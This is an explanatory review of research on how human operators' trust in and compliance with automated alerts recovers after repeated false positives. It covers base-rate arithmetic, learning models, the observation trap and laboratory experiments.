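# How trust in AI alerts recovers after repeated false positives: the evidence and how to measure it

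## What it means to lose and regain trust in an alert

Automated monitors watch computer networks, hospital patients, aircraft and the weather, and alert a person when they detect signs of trouble. Many of those alerts are false. People who receive a lot of false alerts tend to answer later ones more slowly or less often, and some stop answering. Whether they start again once the alerts get better is harder to study, because it requires a monitor that has improved and a person who remembers what it was like before.

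Suppose an analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts. For a year, nineteen in twenty alerts have been false, set off by things like a backup job or a colleague logging in from a hotel. The analyst now leaves most alerts until the afternoon, and some are never opened. Then an engineer rewrites the detection rules over a weekend, and from Monday half of the alerts are real. The new alerts look exactly like the old ones, so the analyst can find out about the change only by opening them or hearing about it from someone else.

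### How a good detector produces bad alerts

An alert is a message from an automated monitor that something may need a person's attention. It is a false positive, or false alarm, when the condition it warns of is absent. A miss is a real event for which the monitor raises no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are true. Much of the research literature calls this positive predictive value. The analyst's monitor went from a precision of 5% to one of 50%. The base rate is how common the event is among everything the monitor examines. High precision is very hard to reach when events are rare.

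Suppose that one event in 10,000 on a network is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million events will include 100 malicious ones, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which makes 9,999 false positives. The analyst receives 10,098 alerts and 99 of them are true, a precision of just under 1%. With b for the base rate, d for the share of real events the detector catches and f for the share of harmless events it flags, the general formula is

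precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

and the table shows how precision moves as f falls while b and d stay put.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts per million events | True alerts per million events | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 0.98% |
| 0.19% | about 1,900 | 99 | about 5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | about 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 99 | about 91% |

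For an alert to be as likely real as false, the false-positive rate must therefore fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Catching more malicious events barely helps, because a detector that caught all of them and still flagged 1% of the harmless ones would only raise precision from 0.98% to 0.99%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same numbers using a medical test, then considered a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching about ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that never missed could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson believed that low precision would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore all alarms, even where there were few enough to investigate every one. The paper did not test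 this belief, and it left the question of what precision a security officer would tolerate to future work.

The phrase "false alarm rate" is confusing because people use it for both the share of harmless events that a monitor flags (1% in the example) and the share of alerts that are false (99%). Axelsson switches between the two meanings within a paragraph. The analyst experiences the second rate. An engineer can cut the first by a factor of five, from 1% to 0.2%, and correctly report a large improvement, while the share of the analyst's alerts that are false falls only from 99% to about 95%. If the analyst's behaviour doesn't change after such a fix, the reason may simply be that nearly all the alerts are still false.

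A fix that improves a monitor's precision may also make it miss more real problems. The simplest way to reduce false positives is to require stronger evidence before raising an alert, but, as Axelsson points out, detection theory links the false positive rate to the miss rate. A detector can catch every intrusion by flagging everything, or avoid all false positives by flagging nothing.

### An attitude and two behaviours

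In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what an analyst thinks of the monitor and what the analyst does about its alerts. *Trust in automation*, a widely used review by Lee and See, separates the two. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the scheme it adopts from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort of using the automation all affect that last step. Trust ratings and logged response times can therefore differ even when both are accurate. One analyst may open every alert because the employer's rules require it, while believing almost none of them. Another may think well of the monitor but respond slowly because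 forty alerts are in the queue.

The behaviour takes two forms. Compliance is acting when the monitor raises an alert, and reliance is not checking while it is silent. Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that these might be two dimensions of trust in a warning system, and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the chance that an alert is true. Reliance should depend on the chance that something is wrong while the monitor is silent, which depends on how often it misses problems.

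In the network example, false positives degrade the information in an alert but barely affect the information in silence. With the 1% false-positive rate, precision is 1%, and one silent event in about 990,000 is a missed intrusion. Cutting the false positives a hundredfold raises precision to 50% but changes the missed-intrusion rate only to about one in a million. This is why false positives are mainly a threat to compliance.

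Compliance and reliance are not fully separate in practice. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no help with the gauge. Others had a voice alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms (40 true alerts and 32 false ones), or prone to misses (8 true alerts and 32 missed failures). Students responded to true alerts in 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid, so misses did not harm compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, so the loss was mostly delay, which Dixon and colleagues attributed to double-checking the gauge.

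The false alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory doesn't predict, even though this aid never missed a failure. Students who received false alarms steered worse in the seconds before any alert had sounded, which suggests that they were glancing at the gauge when they didn't need to. Dixon and colleagues thought one reason might be that false alarms are conspicuous and irritating, so people come to see the whole system as error-prone without considering which kind of error it makes.

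An experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, seems to weaken that explanation. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after every answer, so that both kinds of error were equally visible. Compliance did not depend on how often the green cue was right, but reliance did depend on how often the red cue was right. Students used the green cues when red cues were correct 95% of the time and ignored them when red cues were correct 75% of the time, even though green cues were correct 90% of the time in both groups. Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that reliance requires fairly high precision and that compliance has no matching requirement.

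So compliance is the better measure of recovery from false positives, because misses don't affect it. But the laboratory figures need careful interpretation, because half of the trials in both experiments contained a real event. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid had a precision of 56%, close to that of the analyst's repaired monitor. An alert from that aid gave the students almost no new information, since it raised the probability of a real event only from 50% to 56%. On a network where one event in 10,000 is malicious, an alert with 50% precision means an intrusion is 5,000 times more likely than it was before the alert. People probably respond differently to the two kinds of alert.

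### Crying wolf

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond to alerts more slowly or less often after experiencing false ones. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), a book of laboratory experiments on threats that did not materialize, did much to establish the name in the research literature. *Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013), a thesis on Australian bushfire warnings, describes the method. Breznitz told participants that they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and measured their fear by heart rate and skin conductance. The shock did not come. After a cancelled threat, participants reacted to a new one with less fear. The effect was larger when the cancelled threat had seemed more probable and when the new threat resembled it.

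In some of the experiments, participants could protect themselves. Breznitz gave three successive warnings, A, B and C, before the shock was due, which left people three minutes to act. Most of those who took protective action did so as soon as warning A began. If people at work decide this early, they decide based on the monitor's reputation, before looking at the evidence behind the particular alert.

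In one chapter, Breznitz also reports trying to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarm, but according to Mackie the explanations did not work. Breznitz also held that belief in a warning depends on the ratio of recent true alarms to recent false ones. If that is right, a run of true alarms should restore credibility, though the ratio alone does not determine how long the run must be or how far back "recent" goes. Fear of a shock is also quite different from a decision to open a ticket, and Breznitz thought the effect too complicated to study in its natural environment. Mackie notes that several disaster researchers have called the cry-wolf effect a myth for public warnings, often while conceding that it sometimes happens.

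About a decade later, an experiment came closer to the analyst's situation. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination and attention task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an insistent one. Students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true, for example. Psychologists call this probability matching. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, a dissertation that also reports on 138 students, writes that about 90% behaved this way, while the remaining 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none. Urgency and the difficulty of the main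 task also shifted response rates, but only modestly.

This is the most useful early result for thinking about recovery, because it links how often people respond to how often the alarms are true. If the analyst in the SOC were a probability matcher, they would answer one alert in twenty at 5% precision and, if precision rose to 50%, eventually one in two. This is an extrapolation, since 5% is well outside the range that the students met. The result shows where response rates settle for a given share of true alarms, but not how long someone who has learned the lower share takes to learn the higher one. The all-or-none minority raises a worse problem, because a person who answers no alerts gets no first-hand evidence that the alerts have improved. Response rates alone also can't show whether someone who skips alerts distrusts the monitor or is making sensible use of limited time.

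### Recovery, repair and calibration

Trust recovery is a rise in trust or compliance after a fall, whatever the cause. Trust repair is a deliberate act meant to cause recovery, such as an apology, an explanation or a notice that the monitor has been updated. Either can occur without the other. If the engineer tells nobody about the new rules and the analyst is opening alerts promptly again by the summer, that is recovery without repair. Breznitz's explanations were an attempt at repair, but no recovery followed.

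Either term can describe a good or a bad outcome. Which it is depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the monitor can actually do, which for alerts means its precision. Full restoration is good only if the alerts are precise enough to justify it. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. An analyst who still expects nineteen in twenty of the repaired monitor's alerts to be false is now distrustful in this sense, though the same opinion was accurate on Friday. An analyst who reads the update notice and takes every alert for a real intrusion overtrusts the monitor, since half are still false. If the notice goes out but the new rules don't work, any rise in trust makes calibration worse, even if it looks like an improvement on a questionnaire.

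Calibration concerns what a person believes about the alerts, and does not by itself determine how many they should open. If a missed intrusion would be ruinous and checking an alert takes thirty seconds, it can make sense to open every alert, even when the person knows that only 5% of them are real.

Lee and See add two properties that matter when a monitor changes. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An analyst with poor resolution may trust a monitor that is right 5% of the time about as much as one that is right 50% of the time. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts of a system. Security monitors usually run many detection rules, and an engineer may fix one and leave the rest unchanged. The well-calibrated response is to trust that rule more but not the others, which is hard if people judge a system as a whole, as the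 students with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have done.

The evidence needs to show whether analysts start responding to alerts again after precision improves, and if so how fast, how completely and which analysts do. Speed can be measured in true alerts seen or in time elapsed. An analyst who sees fifty alerts a day and one who sees two a week may need the same number of true alerts to recover, but very different numbers of weeks. The response rate from before the bad period is a fair baseline for full recovery only if the alerts are now as good as they were then. Analysts who join the SOC after precision improves have no lost trust to regain, so they can serve as a comparison group for those who worked there during the bad period.

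## What models predict about recovery

How long recovery takes depends on how people learn about a monitor. Suppose first that the analyst only counts true and false alerts. Recovery is then easy to calculate exactly, and it is very slow.

### An analyst who counts

The analyst estimates precision as the share of inspected alerts that turned out to be true, after adding one imagined true alert and one imagined false alert to the tally. Statisticians call this starting point a Beta(1,1) prior. It treats every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the outset, and it keeps the analyst from concluding after one false alert that all alerts are false. After T true alerts and F false ones,

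estimate = (T + 1) / (T + F + 2)

After 5 true and 95 false alerts, the estimate is 6/102, or about 6%. An engineer then fixes the monitor so that half of its alerts are true. Of the next n alerts that the analyst inspects, about n/2 will be true, so

estimate = (6 + n/2) / (102 + n)

Setting this equal to a target q and solving for n gives

n = (102q − 6) / (0.5 − q)

The analyst must inspect 19.5/0.25 = 78 alerts to reach an estimate of 25%, 34.8/0.1 = 348 to reach 40%, and 798 to reach 45%. The estimate approaches 50% but never reaches it.

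Recovery is slow because the old alerts stay in the tally. The distance between the estimate and the true precision halves only when the analyst has inspected about as many new alerts as old ones, so a longer bad period means a longer recovery. After 50 true and 950 false alerts, reaching 40% takes 3,498 inspections instead of 348. After any long spell at 5% precision, reaching 40% takes about three and a half times as many alerts as the spell contained. The analyst in the SOC, who spent a year with the old rules, would need three and a half years with the new ones at the same number of inspections a day. A fix that removes false positives also reduces the number of alerts, to about a tenth in the network example, so recovery could take decades.

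Researchers have fitted models similar to this one to people's trust ratings. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) used data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that raised alerts about threats in camera images, and who rated their trust after each of 100 trials. In the model, each success adds to one count and each failure to another, and trust is the success count divided by the total. The amounts added vary from person to person, but failures usually add more, so trust levels off below the system's true reliability. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) gives failures about 1.2 times the weight of successes for a tile-moving robot. If false alerts outweighed true ones by the same ratio, the estimate for the repaired monitor would level off near 45%.

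Guo and Yang's model predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, better than two older models, but it fitted some people badly, and four participants reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang acknowledge that the model assumes the system's ability never changes, which is a bigger limitation for studying recovery. Counting all past experience is a good way to learn about a monitor only if its precision is constant, and an engineer may have just fixed it.

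### Forgetting old alerts

Now suppose that old experience loses 5% of its weight with each new alert. The analyst moves the estimate a twentieth of the way towards each outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true alert and 0 for a false one:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (outcome − old estimate)

Psychologists call this the delta rule. When half of the alerts are true, the average distance between an analyst's estimate and 50% shrinks by 5% with each inspection. For an analyst who starts at 5%, the distance after n inspections is 0.45 × 0.95^n. The estimate reaches 40% when this distance falls to 0.1, which takes about 30 alerts regardless of how long the bad period lasted.

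An estimate that adjusts quickly also reacts to chance. Ten false alerts in a row would lower this analyst's estimate from 50% to 30%, even if the monitor had not changed.

People seem to learn more like this than like the counting analyst. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of automated recommendations. After each ship, students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be correct. In most conditions, the accuracy of the recommendations changed without warning. The researchers fitted seven learning models, and a baseline that assumes no learning, to each student's estimates. For 83% of students, one model clearly fitted better than the others. The counting model was the best fit for only 0% to 9%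 of those students, depending on the condition.

The most successful model overall was a delta rule with two speeds. It assumes that a person tracks a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally answers with the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed. The slow rates averaged 1% to 4% per recommendation and the fast rates 11% to 44%. On their own, the slow rates would move an analyst's estimate from 5% to 40% in roughly 37 to 150 inspected alerts, and the fast rates would do so in roughly 3 to 13.

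A slow component would also explain why bad experiences have lasting effects. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which reports two of the three experiments, found that a period of low reliability lowered students' estimates even after reliability had become high. Some students may not have been learning at all. The baseline was the best model for up to 47% of the clearly classified students in a condition, and this share was highest where accuracy had dipped only slightly and briefly.

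### Throwing the old tally away

The analyst could also discard the old estimate and start over. In another model that Strickland and colleagues tested, people keep their estimate until recent outcomes fit it badly enough, then decide that something has changed and count only outcomes from that point on. This model was the best for 9% to 37% of the clearly classified students.

If the analyst believes an announcement that the monitor has changed, it has the same effect as a detected change point, without the wait for evidence. The tally goes back to one imagined true alert and one imagined false one, so the estimate jumps to 50%. This matches the repaired monitor's precision only because of the numbers chosen here, and the estimate would still jump to 50% if the true figure were 20%. But mistakes after a reset don't last long, because the tally is small and each new alert moves the estimate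 a lot. If the fix did nothing and only one of the next 20 alerts is true, the estimate falls to 2/22, or 9%.

A doubtful analyst can learn quickly too. Suppose the announcement says that half of the alerts are now true, and the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the announcement is right and a 90% chance that precision is still 5.9%. A true alert is 8.5 times as likely if the announcement is right, and a false one is about half as likely, so seeing one of each multiplies the odds that it is right by about 4.5. After three true alerts and three false ones, those odds have gone from 9 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour, and the analyst's overall estimate of precision is 46%. The counting analyst would need about a thousand inspections to reach that estimate. The doubtful analyst learns faster only because they allowed for a sudden change.

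### The observation trap

All of these figures are for inspected alerts, and a person who ignores alerts does not learn that the alerts have improved. If the counting analyst inspects one alert in ten, 348 inspections require 3,480 alerts, or about 70 working days at fifty alerts a day.

| How the analyst learns | Inspected alerts needed to reach 40% | Alerts received, if the analyst inspects one in ten |
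|---|---|---|
| Counts everything, after 100 alerts at 5% precision | 348 | 3,480 |
| Counts everything, after 1,000 alerts at 5% precision | 3,498 | 34,980 |
| Discounts old experience by 5% per alert | about 30 | about 300 |
| Gives an announced fix a 10% chance of being real | about 6 | about 60 |

Under any of these rules, an analyst who opens no alerts never recovers trust unless they get information from another source. The share of alerts that people inspect may also change as they learn. A counting analyst who was also a probability matcher, like most of the students Bliss and colleagues studied, would open roughly one alert in seventeen at first and more as the estimate rose. The estimate would reach 25% after about 520 alerts and 40% after about 1,300.

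The general idea comes from research on organisations. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. People and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what has not. If an option looks worse at first than it is, they drop it and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. They correct the opposite mistake because they keep trying options that look better than they are. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise learning reduces this bias, but also makes people and organisations stick longer with options that really are bad.

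People can become too pessimistic about a source even if they never avoid it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) models a learner who samples payoffs with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and about 59% end up below zero. A bad first impression gets more weight because fewer new samples follow to dilute it. Most ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, also end up too pessimistic, though a minority who are too optimistic balance them out on average. In Denrell's model, the bias fades as samples accumulate.

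The analyst is worse off in one respect than the people in Denrell's model, because colleagues who have also stopped opening alerts can't correct the analyst's low estimate. In the model, payoffs never change, so the people who get trapped are those who had bad luck early on. In the SOC, the low estimate was accurate when the analyst formed it, and everyone who worked there during the bad period shares it.

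Other people can break the trap, however. Denrell notes on the summary page *Hot Stove Effect* that friends and bosses expose people to things they would otherwise avoid. A rule that every analyst must open a random tenth of alerts would do this, as would a report on what became of the alerts that nobody opened. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), 80 students used red and green cues to help them sort faulty products from intact ones. Telling students after every decision whether they had been correct increased both their trust in the cues and their use of them when the cues were right 90% of the time. It did not reduce their use of cues that were right 70% of the time.

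In most laboratory experiments, participants learn whether a recommendation was correct even when they rejected it, as the students classifying ships did. Trust probably recovers much faster in these experiments than in a SOC, where analysts get no feedback on an alert that nobody opens unless something goes visibly wrong.

### When ignoring alerts is sensible

Meyer analysed what the best response to a warning would be, and the simplest rule based on expected value is to investigate when

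precision × loss avoided > cost of looking

Suppose checking an alert costs $10 of the analyst's time and catching a real intrusion avoids a $100 loss. Checking alerts is then worthwhile when precision is above 10%. At 5.9%, the average benefit is $5.90 per alert, less than the $10 cost, so an analyst who ignores every alert saves money and may be judging the monitor accurately. If an intrusion would cost $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

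Under this rule, behaviour can recover long before the estimate does. The counting analyst goes from opening no alerts to opening all of them when the estimate passes 10%, which takes 11 inspections after the fix. But the analyst inspects no alerts below that threshold, so the estimate does not change. Saving effort and the observation trap both lead to alerts being left unopened.

The rule also leaves out what the analyst might learn by opening an alert. On average, ten checks on an unchanged monitor lose about $41, but if the monitor has improved to 50%, each alert opened from then on gains $40. With hundreds of alerts still to come and a modest chance that someone has fixed the monitor's rules, an occasional check is worthwhile even when most alerts are not worth opening otherwise.

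*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) examined whether people who ignore alerts follow a rule like this or distrust the monitor. In the study, 56 people ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. They could not verify the alarms, which had a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on which of five groups they were in. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a sound to mark each mistake, then worked without immediate feedback. They estimated how often the alarms were right and rated how much they trusted them.

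The estimates rose almost linearly with true precision, though people overestimated the lowest level and underestimated the two highest. Response rates also rose, jumping sharply between 50% and 70% precision and exceeding 90% at the two highest levels. Trust, however, was lowest at 50% precision and somewhat higher at 10%. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the trust ratings mostly reflected predictability, since an alarm that is nearly always false is consistent. If this also holds when a single monitor improves, the SOC analyst could open more alerts after the repair but report less trust. But each group in the experiment saw only one level of precision and had ten to twelve people.

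Wiczorek and Manzey then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. They found that perceived precision predicted response directly rather than through trust. Perceived precision correlated with response at 0.65, and trust at 0.35. They concluded that people were probably maximising expected value.

The scoring in the experiment only partly supports that. Participants earned 2 points for a correct decision about a container and lost 2 for a wrong one, so answering an alarm earned more points than ignoring it only when precision was above 50%. The sharp rise in responses occurred near that threshold. Below it, though, participants answered roughly the proportion of alarms they believed to be true, when ignoring all of them would have earned more points. Maximising points explains the behaviour at high precision, and probability matching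 describes the rest better.

### Does trust carry the effect?

Other experiments give trust a larger role. In Chancey's 2013 master's thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, 44 people flew a flight simulator while responding to a separate signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. Trust accounted for part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the signals, but none of its effect on how quickly they responded. Delay was the main harm from false alarms in the study by Dixon and colleagues, so a trust rating may miss much of how people's responses to alerts worsen and recover.

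*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) reports an experiment with 88 participants, half in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. Some used a system prone to false alarms, and others used one prone to misses. False alarms reduced compliance, and trust mediated this effect. Misses reduced reliance, but appeared to do so through something other than trust.

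The study also measured three grounds for trust: how well the system performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. False alarms affected compliance through participants' belief in the system's purpose, but only in the high-risk group. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation with the same design and number of participants, argues that trust matters when people face a clear choice and recognise a risk in not depending on the system.

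This could reconcile the findings with those of Wiczorek and Manzey, whose participants risked only points and a small bonus. It would also make trust more important in a SOC than in most laboratory experiments. But mediation analysis can't prove that trust causes compliance. None of these experiments changed trust alone, and a belief about precision could raise both the trust rating and the response rate. Chancey's thesis notes that several studies that accounted for the order of events had failed to find that trust was a mediator.

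In the most recent of these experiments, 68 people monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*). The researchers made false alarms and misses equally noticeable, because false alarms might otherwise do more damage simply by attracting attention. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount, but compliance was lower with the aid prone to false alarms, and reliance was lower with the aid prone to misses.

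Yamani's (2025) slides on the same experiment, in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, also report that trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance, in line with Chancey and Handley. Overall trust can't be the whole explanation, because two groups with about the same trust complied at different rates. People must also have taken account of which kind of error their aid made. Trust grew during the experiment only in people whose aid was perfect; the imperfect aids were right 70% of the time. This is discouraging for a repaired monitor that is right half the time, but none of the drone aids improved during the experiment, and Yamani describes error rates of about 30% as unrealistically high for the systems being studied.

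A person's confidence in their own ability might also matter. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted the automation's advice more often when they thought it more reliable than their own judgement. But Wiczorek and Meyer found that reliance was related to trust and not to self-confidence. If Hutchinson and colleagues are right, an analyst who became good at finding intrusions without the monitor during the bad period may start using it again only if its precision is higher than before.

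### Predictions that separate the accounts

Counting and discounting differ most clearly after a long bad period. If one group has seen 100 alerts at 5% precision and another has seen 1,000, counting predicts that the second will need about ten times as many inspections to recover, while discounting predicts that both will recover at the same time. After inspecting 60 alerts since the fix, an experienced analyst who counts estimates precision at 22%, while one who discounts estimates it at 48%, close to a newcomer's 50%.

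When someone detects that the alerts have improved, their trust should change little at first and then jump. Group averages can hide this, because if team members' trust jumps on different days, the average rises smoothly and looks like gradual learning. Seeing the jump requires a separate record for each person of which alerts they opened and what they found. If people believe an announcement that the alerts have improved, their trust should jump at once, then fall just as quickly if the alerts are as bad as before.

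A researcher could test for the observation trap by showing analysts the outcomes of alerts they had left unopened. Analysts who ignored the monitor because their estimate of its precision was outdated should start responding, while those who already knew its precision and found checking alerts not worth the effort should continue to ignore them.

Changing the cost of a check tests the economic account directly. If a new tool cuts that cost from $10 to $1, the threshold in the example falls from 10% to 1%. An analyst who minimizes expected cost and still believes that only 6% of alerts are real should start opening them immediately, without changing their opinion of the monitor. If trust has an effect beyond those of beliefs and costs, analysts who rate their trust in the monitor higher should open more of its alerts than analysts who expect the same number of the next twenty to be real and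 face the same costs and losses.

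## Experiments in which the system simply gets better

The simplest way to test whether better performance restores trust is to have people use a system that performs badly, improve it without telling them, and repeatedly ask how much they trust it. Researchers have rarely done this with alerts, but they have done it with plant controllers, self-driving cars and computer advice. Whether trust recovers seems to depend on whether the bad performance was a brief lapse or had been there from the start.

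### Faults that go away

The classic experiment is Lee and Moray (1992), *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Their trust rose steadily with experience, fell when a fault occurred, and recovered shortly afterwards. The errors were equipment faults, and the experiment had no alerts.

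Trust recovered quickly but not immediately. Lee (1992) ran four experiments on a plant of this kind for the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and found that a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or lasting. Trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's standing bias for or against automation, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Trust ratings were a good guide to behaviour in this setting.

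Lee also found that operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. This helps trust recover, because an operator who watches a suspect controller closely will soon see that it is working again. With alerts, distrust tends to make operators look less often, which creates the observation trap.

A recent driving experiment tracked the fall and recovery of trust more closely. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated automated car, where they could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. Participants completed three drives of about 15 minutes each and rated their trust eight times per drive when prompted over an intercom. In the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, near the start for half of the participants and near the end for the rest.

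Trust fell immediately after the first swerve. In the early group, it was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully before the end of the drive. Drivers also looked up from their videos when the car failed, but they resumed watching as quickly as they had stopped, while trust took longer to rebuild. If analysts are like these drivers, their behaviour could return to normal before their trust ratings do.

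The swerves were malfunctions, not false alarms or misses, and anyone would notice both when they happened and when they stopped. They also took up less than a minute of the drive, whereas the SOC analyst's bad period lasted a year.

### A system that is bad from the start

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied something closer to a repaired monitor. They asked 98 people, mostly psychology students taking part online, to play a geologist classifying soil samples. Each sample was an image of blue and orange squares in a 51:49 ratio, and participants had to say which colour was more common. An automated aid gave its recommendation first, and then the image appeared for 1.2 seconds, which made the judgement hard enough for good advice to be useful. Neither colour stood for danger, so the aid's errors were simply wrong advice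 rather than false alarms or misses.

After 25 practice trials without the aid, participants did six blocks of 50 trials with it. For 53 of them, the aid's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points per block, from 50% to 100%. The other 45 had the same blocks in reverse order. Before each block, the researchers told participants that they were moving to a new site and that the aid's accuracy could vary with local conditions, but not whether it had gone up or down. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct. Every ten trials, they rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" from 0 to 100.

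Trust in the improving aid fell roughly linearly from block to block, although Rittenberg and colleagues had expected it to rise. It did not rise even during the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct. Trust in the deteriorating aid rose slightly at first and then also fell.

This result is much worse than any of the learning models predicts for someone who can see the outcomes. A participant who counted all right and wrong recommendations equally would have estimated the aid's accuracy at 50% after the first block and 75% after the last. One who gave less weight to older recommendations would have ended with an estimate close to 100%.

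In a second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. It improved to 80%, 90% and then 100%, where it stayed for the last three blocks. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust rises as a system improves only if the system starts out reasonably good, and they suggested about 70% accuracy as a target for new automation. In another experiment that varied a system's accuracy, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that 70% seemed to be the threshold between rising and falling trust.

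This comparison needs caution because the researchers recruited the 70% group later, so participants were not randomly assigned to an aid. In the first block, the 70% group trusted its aid less than the 50% group trusted an aid that was no better than chance, which suggests that the groups differed from the start or that people could not tell the two levels apart. The 70% group also had a perfect aid for half of the experiment, while the 50% group had one for only the last sixth. With another hundred perfect trials, the 50% group might have recovered as well.

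The first experiment also had no group whose aid stayed the same. Trust fell in both of its groups, and boredom with 300 nearly identical pictures could explain some of the decline. But boredom can't explain all of it, because trust rose in the 70% group, which saw just as many pictures.

### Did people stop checking?

The research group's explanation, given in a Dalhousie University blog post, describes a form of the observation trap. Participants learned early on that their own judgement was probably better than the aid's, so they stopped assessing its recommendations. Nobody told them the right answers, so they had no other way to find out that the aid was improving.

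Participants in the improving group got more answers right as the aid got better, which Rittenberg and colleagues took as a sign that participants were still using its advice at least some of the time. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they used it more, because accuracy can rise without any change in behaviour. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone, follows the aid in 40% of disagreements, and makes mistakes independently of it. This person gets 62% of answers right with an aid that is right half of the time, and 82% with a perfect aid.

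Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the task with 80 online workers, who answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. They measured use of the advice directly, as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. This share rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the deteriorating aid. The difference between the two trends was clear, although neither trend was clear by itself. Trust did not change noticeably in either group.

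So people made somewhat more use of a better aid without reporting more trust in it. They were still paying attention to the advice, at least in this version, where they had to respond to it on every trial, but they may have been unable to tell how good it was. Without feedback, their only evidence about the aid was how often it agreed with them. A person who judges the images independently and is right 70% of the time would agree with an aid that is right half the time on 25 trials in 50, and with a perfect aid on 35. Each 10-percentage-point improvement in the aid's accuracy therefore adds only two agreements per block, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

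Overconfidence would make this worse. The person in the example would disagree with even the perfect aid on 15 trials in 50, and anyone who trusts their own judgment will count those disagreements as the aid's mistakes. Holland and colleagues report that participants rated their confidence in their own ability at about 80 out of 100 on average, and suspected that they needed feedback to judge it properly.

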